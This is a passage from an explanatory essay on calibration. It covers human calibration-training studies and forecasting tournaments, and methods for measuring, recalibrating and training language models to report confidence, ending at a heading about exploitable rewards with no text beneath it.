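| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Miscalibration (average squared gap) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration. The experts were no better calibrated than the untrained group, but all eight were underconfident, while the untrained group was overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspect that the experts tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. Years earlier, 19 employees of a similar research institute who knew nothing about calibration had been severely overconfident.

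Sensitivity measures how far people's confidence keeps up with changes in difficulty:

(average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard questions) / (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions).

The quiz player's sensitivity is (85 − 75)/(90 − 60), or 0.33. Cutting every estimate by ten points doesn't change it, but better monitoring raises it to 0.9. The trained group's sensitivity was no higher than the untrained group's, which suggests that training lowered their estimates without improving their monitoring.

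The trained group may also have been lucky that its test was about as hard as its last round of training. Its members got about 67% of the answers right on both, so the probabilities they had learned to give still suited the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where it got 63% right, compared with 78% for untrained people and 58% for experts. On a much easier test, the untrained group might have looked better calibrated than the trained one.

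The hard-easy effect can arise without irrationality. Someone who can't tell hard questions from easy ones has to give them all the same probability. Even if that probability is right on average, it will be too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones.

People in the 1980 study had some information that they failed to use. When they said 50% on an easy question, meaning they were purely guessing, they were right about 59% of the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that people might have to assess a question's difficulty separately and then adjust their first feeling of confidence. Neither researcher had consciously done this, although both were more sensitive to difficulty than the average expert.

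### A course that helped on one task and hurt on another

The two hypotheses predict different results for people who are overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Better monitoring should improve calibration on both tasks, while a bias shift should improve it on one and worsen it on the other. Kelly and Mandel encountered this mix of overconfidence and underconfidence by chance when they tested a commercial course from Hubbard's company on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course took three to four hours and included six practice tests with feedback.

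Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two urban areas had more people. They also gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 urban areas. Averaged over the two occasions, their ranges contained the true population only 56% of the time, while their confidence in the true-or-false answers was 12 points too low.

After the course, the analysts' ranges contained the truth much more often, but the analysts had become more underconfident on the true-or-false statements. Their accuracy on those statements fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points. The drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

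Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure is small because two opposite errors nearly cancel. Ranges were still more than ten points overconfident, while true-or-false answers were underconfident by a similar amount. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only true-or-false answers.

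Kelly and Mandel also found that the analysts whose calibration improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other (the correlation between gains was −0.06). They take this as further evidence against better monitoring, but it is weak evidence. With only 20 questions per test, chance can easily move an analyst's score by ten points, which would hide a modest correlation. And if the analysts had simply absorbed a general warning to different degrees, those who lowered their confidence most on one task should also have done so on the other, but the changes in over- or underconfidence didn't correlate either (−0.10).

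The fall in confidence on a task where people were already underconfident is more informative. The study had no comparison group, but practice alone seems unlikely to have caused the fall. The course itself encouraged caution by telling trainees they would probably be overconfident and by using tables that showed two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. Kelly and Mandel suggest that a course giving equal attention to both errors might work better.

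### From one subject to another

Training that lowers people's confidence across the board can still help in a new subject if they are overconfident there too. In *Realism of confidence judgments*, Adams and Adams (1961) trained people on several tasks and found that their calibration also improved on a task they hadn't practiced, though by less. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved on some related tasks but not on others.

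Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested whether feedback on general knowledge would affect eyewitness memory. They showed 96 students a film clip about three minutes long and gave them 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later, the students answered 50 questions about the clip. On the first page of this second test, some students read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge questions, others read only that most people are overconfident, and a third group read nothing about confidence.

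Students who read either message averaged 56% confidence and were 6 points overconfident, compared with 69% and 17 points for the others. The messages did not make students better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, as improved monitoring should have done. A broader measure of calibration didn't improve either, but this is weak evidence because each student had only 50 answers to spread over 16 possible confidence levels.

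Bornstein and Zickafoose suggest that courts could give witnesses a general-knowledge quiz to help jurors decide how far to trust the witnesses' confidence. But students' overconfidence on general-knowledge and eyewitness tests correlated at only 0.17, and at 0.34 in an earlier experiment with 117 students. Bornstein and Zickafoose acknowledge that even the higher figure explains only about 12% of the variation in eyewitness overconfidence. Jurors could therefore learn little about any particular witness from a quiz.

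Training had a less certain effect in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, where Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering for ranges they were 80% sure contained the true answer. After a general-knowledge test, 25 of them received an emailed document showing their own calibration curve and encouraging wider ranges. On new general-knowledge questions, the share of this group's ranges that contained the true answer rose from 42% to 59%.

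On questions about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal, the trained group's ranges contained the truth 50% of the time. That was eight percentage points better than the group's first general-knowledge score, which suggests that about half of the benefit carried over. But it was no better than the score of the 29 people who had received no feedback, which suggests that none of it did. The groups were small, and the researchers moved two people from the trained group to the no-feedback group after they failed a quiz on the feedback, which makes the comparison less reliable.

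This result is a problem for both hypotheses. The petroleum ranges were much too narrow, so widening all of them would have helped, even without better monitoring. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that people didn't realize the advice also applied to their own field. Bornstein and Zickafoose's students could hardly miss the connection, because the warning appeared at the start of the test on the film clip. People may need to be reminded of even simple advice when they turn to a new subject.

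Earlier training also seems to have had no lasting effect. In the petroleum study, 31 people had taken a course that taught calibration, yet people who reported earlier training were about as badly calibrated as the others.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more optimistic about generic training. Their students' football forecasts improved modestly, and they think this suggests that such training can carry over to a different subject. However, the improvement could have come from a bias shift, and they present the result only as a proof of concept.

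### Weather forecasters, bridge players and physicians

Some professionals are well calibrated in their own work. Kelly and Mandel list weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, all of whom soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year, enough to notice if it rains on only half of the days given a 70% chance. A bridge player who bids to win a certain number of tricks learns the result within minutes.

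Physicians also make many uncertain judgments but often don't find out clearly whether they were right. A patient may recover without a firm diagnosis or go to another hospital. If a patient improves after taking antibiotics for a suspected bacterial infection, the drug may have worked, or the illness may have been a virus that cleared up by itself. Kelly and Mandel cite research that found overconfidence in clinicians' diagnoses and in cancer specialists' predictions of how well new treatments would do in trials.

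Slow feedback doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Intelligence analysts also get little timely feedback, but studies of Canadian analysts have found their forecasts underconfident, especially when they are likely to be held accountable for mistakes, since hedging makes them harder to blame. Without regular results, neither overconfidence nor underconfidence gets corrected.

Giving professionals feedback in a training course may not be enough to make up for this. Studies usually find that performance feedback improves calibration, but Kelly and Mandel list a 2023 study by Doussau and colleagues among the exceptions. That study used feedback to train people to predict the results of cancer trials.

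Besides getting fast feedback, weather forecasters answer the same kinds of questions year after year, usually with a similar mix of easy and hard cases, and they start from the output of computer models. A rule such as "subtract five percentage points when the model gives a probability near 100%" can keep working as long as the weather and the model stay much the same. Forecasters' good record on weather therefore doesn't show that they would be calibrated about politics or medicine. Kelly and Mandel cite two 1985 studies, by Keren and by Solomon and colleagues, as evidence that calibration does not easily carry over from one task to another.

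### Long horizons and unprecedented change

Forecasts about the distant future have the slowest feedback. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants made forecasts about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts.

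Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

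Faster progress in AI makes all four results more likely, so they may together be little more than a single surprise. That surprise was still large, because the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3%.

Giving higher probabilities to every unlikely event would not necessarily have helped. If a forecaster had said 10% instead of 2.3% for the Olympiad result and many other unlikely events, their Brier score would have improved only if more than about one in 16 of those events happened. The institute notes that many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

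Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. No single correction for optimism or pessimism about technology would have fixed both sets of forecasts.

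Superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Superforecasters may have learned from earlier competitions that dramatic changes rarely happen before a question closes. This expectation helps on most questions, but not when change is unusually fast.

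The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. But people who did well on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100 than people who did badly. So their records don't yet help anyone choose between high and low estimates. More questions will have answers in 2030.

Better monitoring might not have prevented the surprise about AI, because people's sense of confidence can mislead them. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) analyzed 16 experiments with two-choice questions. People were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people got right, but the reverse was true on questions that most people got wrong.

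Koriat (2008) suggests a reason. People give the popular answer faster and choose it more consistently if asked again. If this ease and consistency make them feel confident, their confidence will be a good guide to whether they're right as long as the popular answer is usually right. These experiments didn't involve forecasts, but confidence may mislead forecasters in a similar way when the world changes in a new way. In 2022, the idea that AI was many years from an Olympiad gold medal may have come easily to most forecasters and so felt more certain than it was.

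### Which hypothesis fits better

A bias shift explains most of the training results better than improved monitoring does. The clearest evidence is that Kelly and Mandel's analysts lowered their confidence even where it was already too low. Friedman found that lower certainty accounted for nearly all of his officials' improvement, which fits this explanation. In the classic training experiment, almost all of the gain came after one round of feedback, and Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought this pointed to a simple adjustment of the numbers.

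The best evidence that people can learn to monitor their own accuracy comes from Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. They measured how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for how well people did the task. This separation improved in the trained group but not in the control group. The trained group's average confidence also rose, so they had not simply learned to report lower confidence.

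However, in *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues argue that inconsistent instructions and a flawed reward system were enough to explain the result. In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) corrected these problems in a new experiment and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

Some evidence still suggests that monitoring is a skill people can improve, at least within one task. Baranski and Petrusic found that telling people after each difficult visual judgment whether they were right improved their discrimination. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that people who monitor themselves well in one domain tend to do so in others, although part of the skill is specific to each domain. Training in one subject might therefore help in another. The experts in the 1980 study were about twice as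 sensitive to difficulty as the trained group, which a bias shift can't explain. But nobody had tested them before they began studying calibration, so they may always have been more sensitive.

The bias-shift explanation also doesn't predict when people will apply what they have learned. The petroleum engineers were overconfident in their own field, yet they may not have used the advice there. In the 2022 tournament, a general instruction to give lower numbers could not have helped forecasters identify which technologies would advance faster than they expected.

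Whether a trained forecaster's calibration carries over depends on the difficulty of the new questions as well as their subject. Calibration on a test where the forecaster got two-thirds of the answers right is a poor guide to calibration on one where they get nine in ten right, even if both tests are about the populations of cities.

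## Getting a probability out of a language model

Subject and difficulty affect a language model's calibration too. Before measuring that calibration, someone has to decide what counts as the model's confidence, because token probability, stated confidence and sampling agreement can give very different results.

### One question, three numbers

Suppose we ask a model which city hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics. The answer is Oslo, but Helsinki is a tempting mistake because it hosted the Summer Games that year. The table shows invented probabilities for the replies the model might give.

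| Reply | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Helsinki" | 30% | Helsinki |
| "Oslo" | 26% | Oslo |
| "Oslo, Norway" | 20% | Oslo |
| "It was Oslo" | 16% | Oslo |
| "Cortina d'Ampezzo" | 8% | Cortina |

We get the token probability of a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. This model starts its reply with "Oslo" 46% of the time. After "Oslo", it stops 57% of the time and adds ", Norway" the other 43%, so the probability is 26% for "Oslo" alone and 20% for "Oslo, Norway". Multiplying penalizes long replies, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the parts' probabilities instead. For "Oslo, Norway" that is √(0.46 × 0.43), or about 44%.

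To get a stated confidence, we ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. It might write "Oslo" and "95%".

To measure sampling agreement, we ask the model the question 50 times. If 31 replies mean Oslo, 15 mean Helsinki and 4 mean Cortina, the model's confidence in Oslo is 62%. Depending on the method, the same model's confidence in the same answer is 26%, 95% or 62%. We can only tell which method to trust by testing them on many questions.

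Sampling agreement works only if we group the replies by meaning. Without grouping, the most common reply in the table is "Helsinki", which is wrong. Researchers often use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard form before counting. That model can make mistakes, such as treating Kristiania, Oslo's name until 1925, as a different city.

Counting can also overstate confidence. Suppose a model's replies are equally likely to mean Oslo or Helsinki. Ten replies often won't split evenly, so the leading answer will get 6.2 on average, which suggests 62% confidence when the real figure is 50%. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing the answer from one set of replies and measuring its share in another. They prove that this reduces calibration error on hard questions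 and makes little difference on easy ones. Their sampling methods also did better than stated confidence in tests of five commercial models.

Much of this work builds on two older papers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the token probability of "True" as the confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when models trained with human feedback wrote out a probability, it was better calibrated than the probability they assigned to their answer. Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many commercial services hide token probabilities. Recent comparisons have been less favorable to written probabilities.

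### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

A base model is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training, where it learns to predict the next token. It isn't trained to report its confidence, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) finds that the sampling agreement of base models is usually well calibrated, and offers an explanation.

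Training to predict text uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose that on some type of question the model gives 70% to one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If the model scaled down the probabilities of all wordings of that meaning to total 60%, and scaled up the rest to total 40%, its average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. Training should already have found improvements like this if they are easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds the easy adjustments, and have only partial proofs of this.

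An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its reply is to mean Oslo. Otherwise it can't determine whether to make an opening such as "It was" more or less likely. The model should be able to make this prediction for simple factual questions, but not for a math problem it can answer only after a page of working.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia and math, with 50 replies to each question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Base models that reasoned step by step through math problems were underconfident. For instance, if 30 of 50 solutions reached the same number and the other 20 reached many different wrong ones, agreement would be only 60%, even though the leading answer on such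 problems was almost always right.

Developers usually train base models further so that they follow instructions, and many of the resulting models were overconfident. The final version of the paper's abstract attributes this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but one of the paper's comparisons suggests that the cause is training on people's preferences between answers. A base model and a version trained further on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, while a third version, also trained on preferences, was not. Training on examples uses a proper scoring rule, unlike training on preferences. The comparison covers only one family of small models, so it doesn't settle the matter.

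### Agreement on science questions

Müller and colleagues found that agreement among sampled responses can work well even in models that have had this further training. They collected 685,000 responses to science and math questions from up to 20 models and compared four ways of measuring confidence in long answers. Only agreement among ten responses gave well-calibrated results.

Stated confidence did badly because most models wrote the same few high numbers whether they were right or wrong. The method from Kadavath and colleagues did no better, since many models gave "True" a probability near 100% every time. The fourth method multiplied confidence scores for individual tokens, which gives long answers a score near zero. A 1,000-token answer in which every token scores 99% gets only 0.004%.

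These results seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that both further training and step-by-step reasoning can spoil the calibration of agreement. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. One of Müller and colleagues' main comparisons is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and a model that is 20 points underconfident at every level would still get a perfect correlation. On multiple-choice questions, they also asked the models to judge each option separately, which is a different task from producing an answer. But Müller and colleagues' calibration curves lie close to the diagonal, so agreement seems to be more robust than the theory alone suggests.

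Agreement among responses is a misleading measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten responses and appear 100% confident. Measuring agreement also requires generating ten responses instead of one.

In a separate test, Müller and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter, then measured the probability each model gave that letter's token. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, even when they were often wrong. Two families of reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, avoided this and were calibrated about as well as their base models or better. This may be because they discussed several options before choosing one, but their developers have not published enough about the training to confirm it.

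Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that one model stated only eight different confidence values on a whole set of classification questions, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. They recommend averaging the values the model could state, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of writing "95", a 30% chance of writing "90" and a 10% chance of writing "80", the weighted confidence is 92%. This gives finer distinctions at no extra cost, but it requires access to token probabilities.

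### The same answer measured in different ways

The text that comes before an answer can change its token probability even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models to give short answers to four sets of questions and state a probability for each answer. They then measured each answer's token probability both after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced it. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

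| | Token probability, bare question | Token probability, full prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (points) | 31 | 31 | 43 |
| Discrimination | 57% | 76% | 70% |

Although the calibration errors were equal, the average token probability rose from 15% after the bare question, which was usually too low, to 73% after the full prompt, which was always too high. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the choice of prompt determined whether token probability or stated confidence had the smaller calibration error, so a researcher could make either method look better calibrated without changing any answers. If the model will use the score to decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring token probability after the prompt that produced that answer.

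Stated confidence also depended on how a correct answer was worded, which shouldn't matter. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer, the models' confidence was about 11 points higher if it used the question set's standard wording than if it used another accepted wording. Confidence was only about 6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. The models were small and gave short answers without reasoning first, so these figures may not apply to today's strongest models.

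Other rewordings make little difference. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence measures on 11 models and found that most barely changed when the instructions were reworded. The rewordings were mild, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and always asked for a short answer. Most of the change Kim and Kang saw came from adding a request for a short answer to a prompt that had contained only the question.

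Xia and colleagues found a more serious fault. Most measures also barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. A model might give 80% to "Oslo" and 79% to "Helsinki" for the same question. Such a measure can still do well on ordinary tests. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of getting that question right. These confidences had almost no calibration error and a discrimination of 83%, because they separated easy questions from hard ones. But they would not help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

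### Making the model consider alternatives

Only one of several rival answers can be right, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%. Friedman's security officials gave totals slightly above 100%, and language models can exceed it by much more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals over four options of 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have given the answers itself, and 135% to 243% when the user appeared to have given them.

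One remedy is to ask for all the probabilities at once. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, told models to list the possible answers and divide 100% among them, including "None of the above" for anything not listed. For the Olympics question, a model might write Oslo 60%, Helsinki 30%, Cortina 5% and none of the above 5%. The table compares this prompt's calibration error with that of an ordinary request for an answer and its probability.

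| Model and questions | One probability | Spread over alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, medical cases with free answers | 26 points | 3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, medical cases with free answers | 28 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4.1, trivia needing several facts | 29 points | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, easier medical questions with fixed options | 3 points | 10 points |

The prompt helped most on hard questions, where the models had been very overconfident. In the last row it made calibration worse. It seems to lower confidence in general, as calibration training often does in people, but it also improved discrimination in most of these tests, which lowering every estimate by the same amount could not do. The models also wrote longer reasoning with this prompt. Longer instructions that didn't ask for the whole distribution didn't produce a comparable gain, so having to divide up the probability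 seems to matter more than the extra guidance.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) instead have the model invent rival answers and judge each one separately. They suspect that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is given. For example, it might give 60% both to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

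The method uses this inconsistency to correct the original number. Suppose the model gives 95% to Oslo, 70% to Helsinki and 25% to Cortina when it judges them one at a time. These add up to 190%, so the corrected confidence in Oslo is 95/190, or 50%. A separate program reduces the weight of rival answers that repeat one another or that, like "the capital of Norway", don't contradict the original answer. Finally, the method averages the result with sampling agreement, which was 62% in the earlier example, to get 56%.

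On two sets of short factual questions, this method reduced calibration error by 9 to 10 points on average compared with the next best method. It also did better with ten calls to the model than sampling agreement did with 100. The correction assumes that the model exaggerates its confidence in every rival answer by the same factor. It works only if the model can generate plausible rivals, and a model that was never exposed to the right answer may list only weak ones.

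### How often models' ranges contain the truth

Like people, models tend to give 90% ranges that contain the true value less than 90% of the time. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges for 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of earlier articles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79% of the time, compared with 62% for the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since may be closer to 90%.

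The test may also make the models look better than they are, because not every question required a forecast. One was about how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure that governments had settled in 2024.

The ranges contained the truth more than 80% of the time for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Asking for a specific confidence level helped. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 75% of the time when the model was asked for 90% confidence, compared with 68% when it was given no figure. The models also gave wider ranges for quantities they estimated badly, so they could partly tell hard questions from easy ones.

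Other tests have found much worse results. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. This may be partly because the prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which could have led models to give the small margin of error of a large survey instead of a range that reflected their own uncertainty.

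Asking some models for a higher level of confidence hardly changes how often their ranges contain the right answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. When GPT-4o mini, a small model, was asked for 90% ranges, they contained the right answer 63% of the time. When it was asked for 99% ranges, they did so 64% of the time.

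Wider ranges don't help if they are in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well eight models predicted the performance of algorithms. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the real variation in performance, but seven models did worse than random ranges.

### Recalibration

If a model's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, we can correct it afterward. The usual method is temperature scaling. For a single claim, it raises the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the temperature. We choose the *T* that gives the best logarithmic score on questions whose answers we know.

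With *T* = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A stated confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The square root of 19 is about 4.4, and odds of 4.4 to 1 mean 81%. Similarly, 99% becomes 91%, 80% becomes 67%, and 50% stays the same. Like other corrections of this kind, this rescaling can't add discrimination. If a model gives 95% for every answer, they all become 81%.

Another method widens a model's ranges to fit its past errors. For each past question, Hobor and colleagues divided the distance between the model's estimate and the truth by the width of the model's range. Suppose the distance was at most three widths on 95% of those questions. If the model now estimates 20% with a range of 18% to 22%, the width is four points, so the corrected range extends 12 points each way, from 8% to 32%. After this correction, most models' ranges contained the truth about 95% of the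 time. But Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each set of questions, so the result doesn't show that a correction would work on a new subject.

### Why recalibration fails on a new subject

Suppose we fit the temperature of 2 to history questions, and the model goes on stating 95% in other subjects.

| Subject | Stated confidence | After recalibration | Share right (invented) |
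|---|---|---|---|
| History | 95% | 81% | 81% |
| Drug doses | 95% | 81% | 55% |
| School arithmetic | 95% | 81% | 97% |

The correction is still 26 points too high for drug doses. In arithmetic, it turns a 2-point error into a 16-point one.

A correction can still work when the model's accuracy falls. Suppose the model gets only 67% right in a fourth subject. If its stated confidence there falls to 80%, the same correction gives exactly 67%. If it still states 95%, the corrected figure is 14 points too high. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a correction can work or fail with the same gap in accuracy, so the gap is only a weak warning sign.

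Afrin and Shihab studied models that grade other models' work. Corrections fitted to one task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another, compared with 9% for corrections fitted to 16 examples from the new task. The two corrections used slightly different formulas, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, anyone who can check a few answers in the new task should probably do so before relying on a correction from another task.

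Changing the prompt can cause the same problem within a single subject. Kim and Kang found that corrections fitted to token probabilities from one prompt did not work on those from another.

If confidence stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, the only correction left is to replace every number with the average accuracy, which must be estimated from new answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports this loss of discrimination on very hard biomedical questions, where it fell to about 50%, the level of chance.

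Fitting a correction to several subjects at once may help it carry over to new ones, but pooling the data isn't enough, because the pooled correction can be right on average and wrong in every subject. Yu, Bates and colleagues proposed a better method for image classifiers in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022). They found the best temperature for each type of image, then trained a simple formula to predict the temperature from an image's features. The formula could then set a temperature for each new image, even one from an unfamiliar source.

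On microscope images of cells from experiments not used in the fitting, one program's calibration error was 26 points without correction, 14 with a single pooled temperature and 5 with predicted temperatures. On photos of landmarks, the error fell only from 11 points to 10. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when new images resemble some of those used to fit it.

The evidence for language models is thinner. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction that turned token probabilities into estimates of sampling agreement. It worked well on the questions used to fit it, but did worse than no correction when moved from one set of math problems to another. A version that learned more than this simple conversion transferred better. When the language of the problems changed, its calibration error was 8 points, compared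 with 14 for uncorrected token probabilities.

### Guessing and declining to answer

A model that guesses at every question can still be well calibrated if it gives its guesses low probabilities. Declining most of the questions it would get wrong doesn't ensure good calibration, because the model may still be overconfident on the rest, for example by stating 99% on answers that are right 85% of the time.

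We can measure how often a model guesses by dividing the number of questions it answered wrong by the number it either answered wrong or declined. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 60%, so of the other 40 questions it answers 24 wrong and declines 16. The second has a rate of 5%, so it answers two wrong and declines 38. The second model is safer for someone who will act on its answers without checking them. But we can't tell from the rate how many of the declined questions a model could have answered correctly, or anything about the probabilities attached to its answers.

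Calibrated probabilities let users choose how likely an answer must be to be right before they accept it. A user who gains one point for a right answer and loses three for a wrong one benefits from answering only when the probability of being right is above 75%. Someone brainstorming names for a quiz team may accept answers at 20%. A model that decides for itself when to decline applies the same threshold to both users, and they can't see how close it came to answering.

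Declining also changes which questions a model is scored on. In Hobor and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions when set to reason briefly, and its typical error on the rest was 16%. When set to reason at length, it answered every question, and its typical error rose to 21%. Hobor and colleagues attribute the lower error with brief reasoning to the model skipping harder questions. A fair comparison of two models' calibration should therefore use only questions that both answered, or report how many each declined.

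## Training language models to report calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities instead of correcting its numbers afterward. Most recent attempts use reinforcement learning, and the results depend heavily on the reward.

### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the winner of an obscure prize. A guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favors the guess. A guess stated with 100% confidence earns as much as the same guess stated with 10% confidence, so this reward does not discourage overconfidence.

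In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared this standard training with a version that also rewards calibration. They asked both models who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and both gave the wrong person. The model with standard training reported 100% confidence. The model trained for calibration reported 25%, after writing that the name was not well known in oceanography.

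The same difference appeared across whole sets of questions. After standard training, the model gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six sets of questions unlike those used in training, its average calibration error rose from 40 points before training to 46 after, while the share of right answers hardly changed.

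### Rewarding right answers and honest numbers together

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model outputs its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that value. The total is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81.

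Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The correctness part earns *p* on average. The expected Brier loss, as the proof that the Brier score is proper showed, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The expected reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If Oslo has a 60% chance of being right and Helsinki has 30%, the expected reward with honest confidence is 0.36 for Oslo and 0.09 for Helsinki. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so even guessing Helsinki is better than answering wrong on purpose.

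RLCR changes how much the model gains from becoming more accurate. Under the standard reward, raising the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points always adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. This could slow learning on hard questions, but in Damani and colleagues' main experiment the two kinds of training produced nearly the same accuracy (62% and 63%).

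### Rewards that a model can exploit

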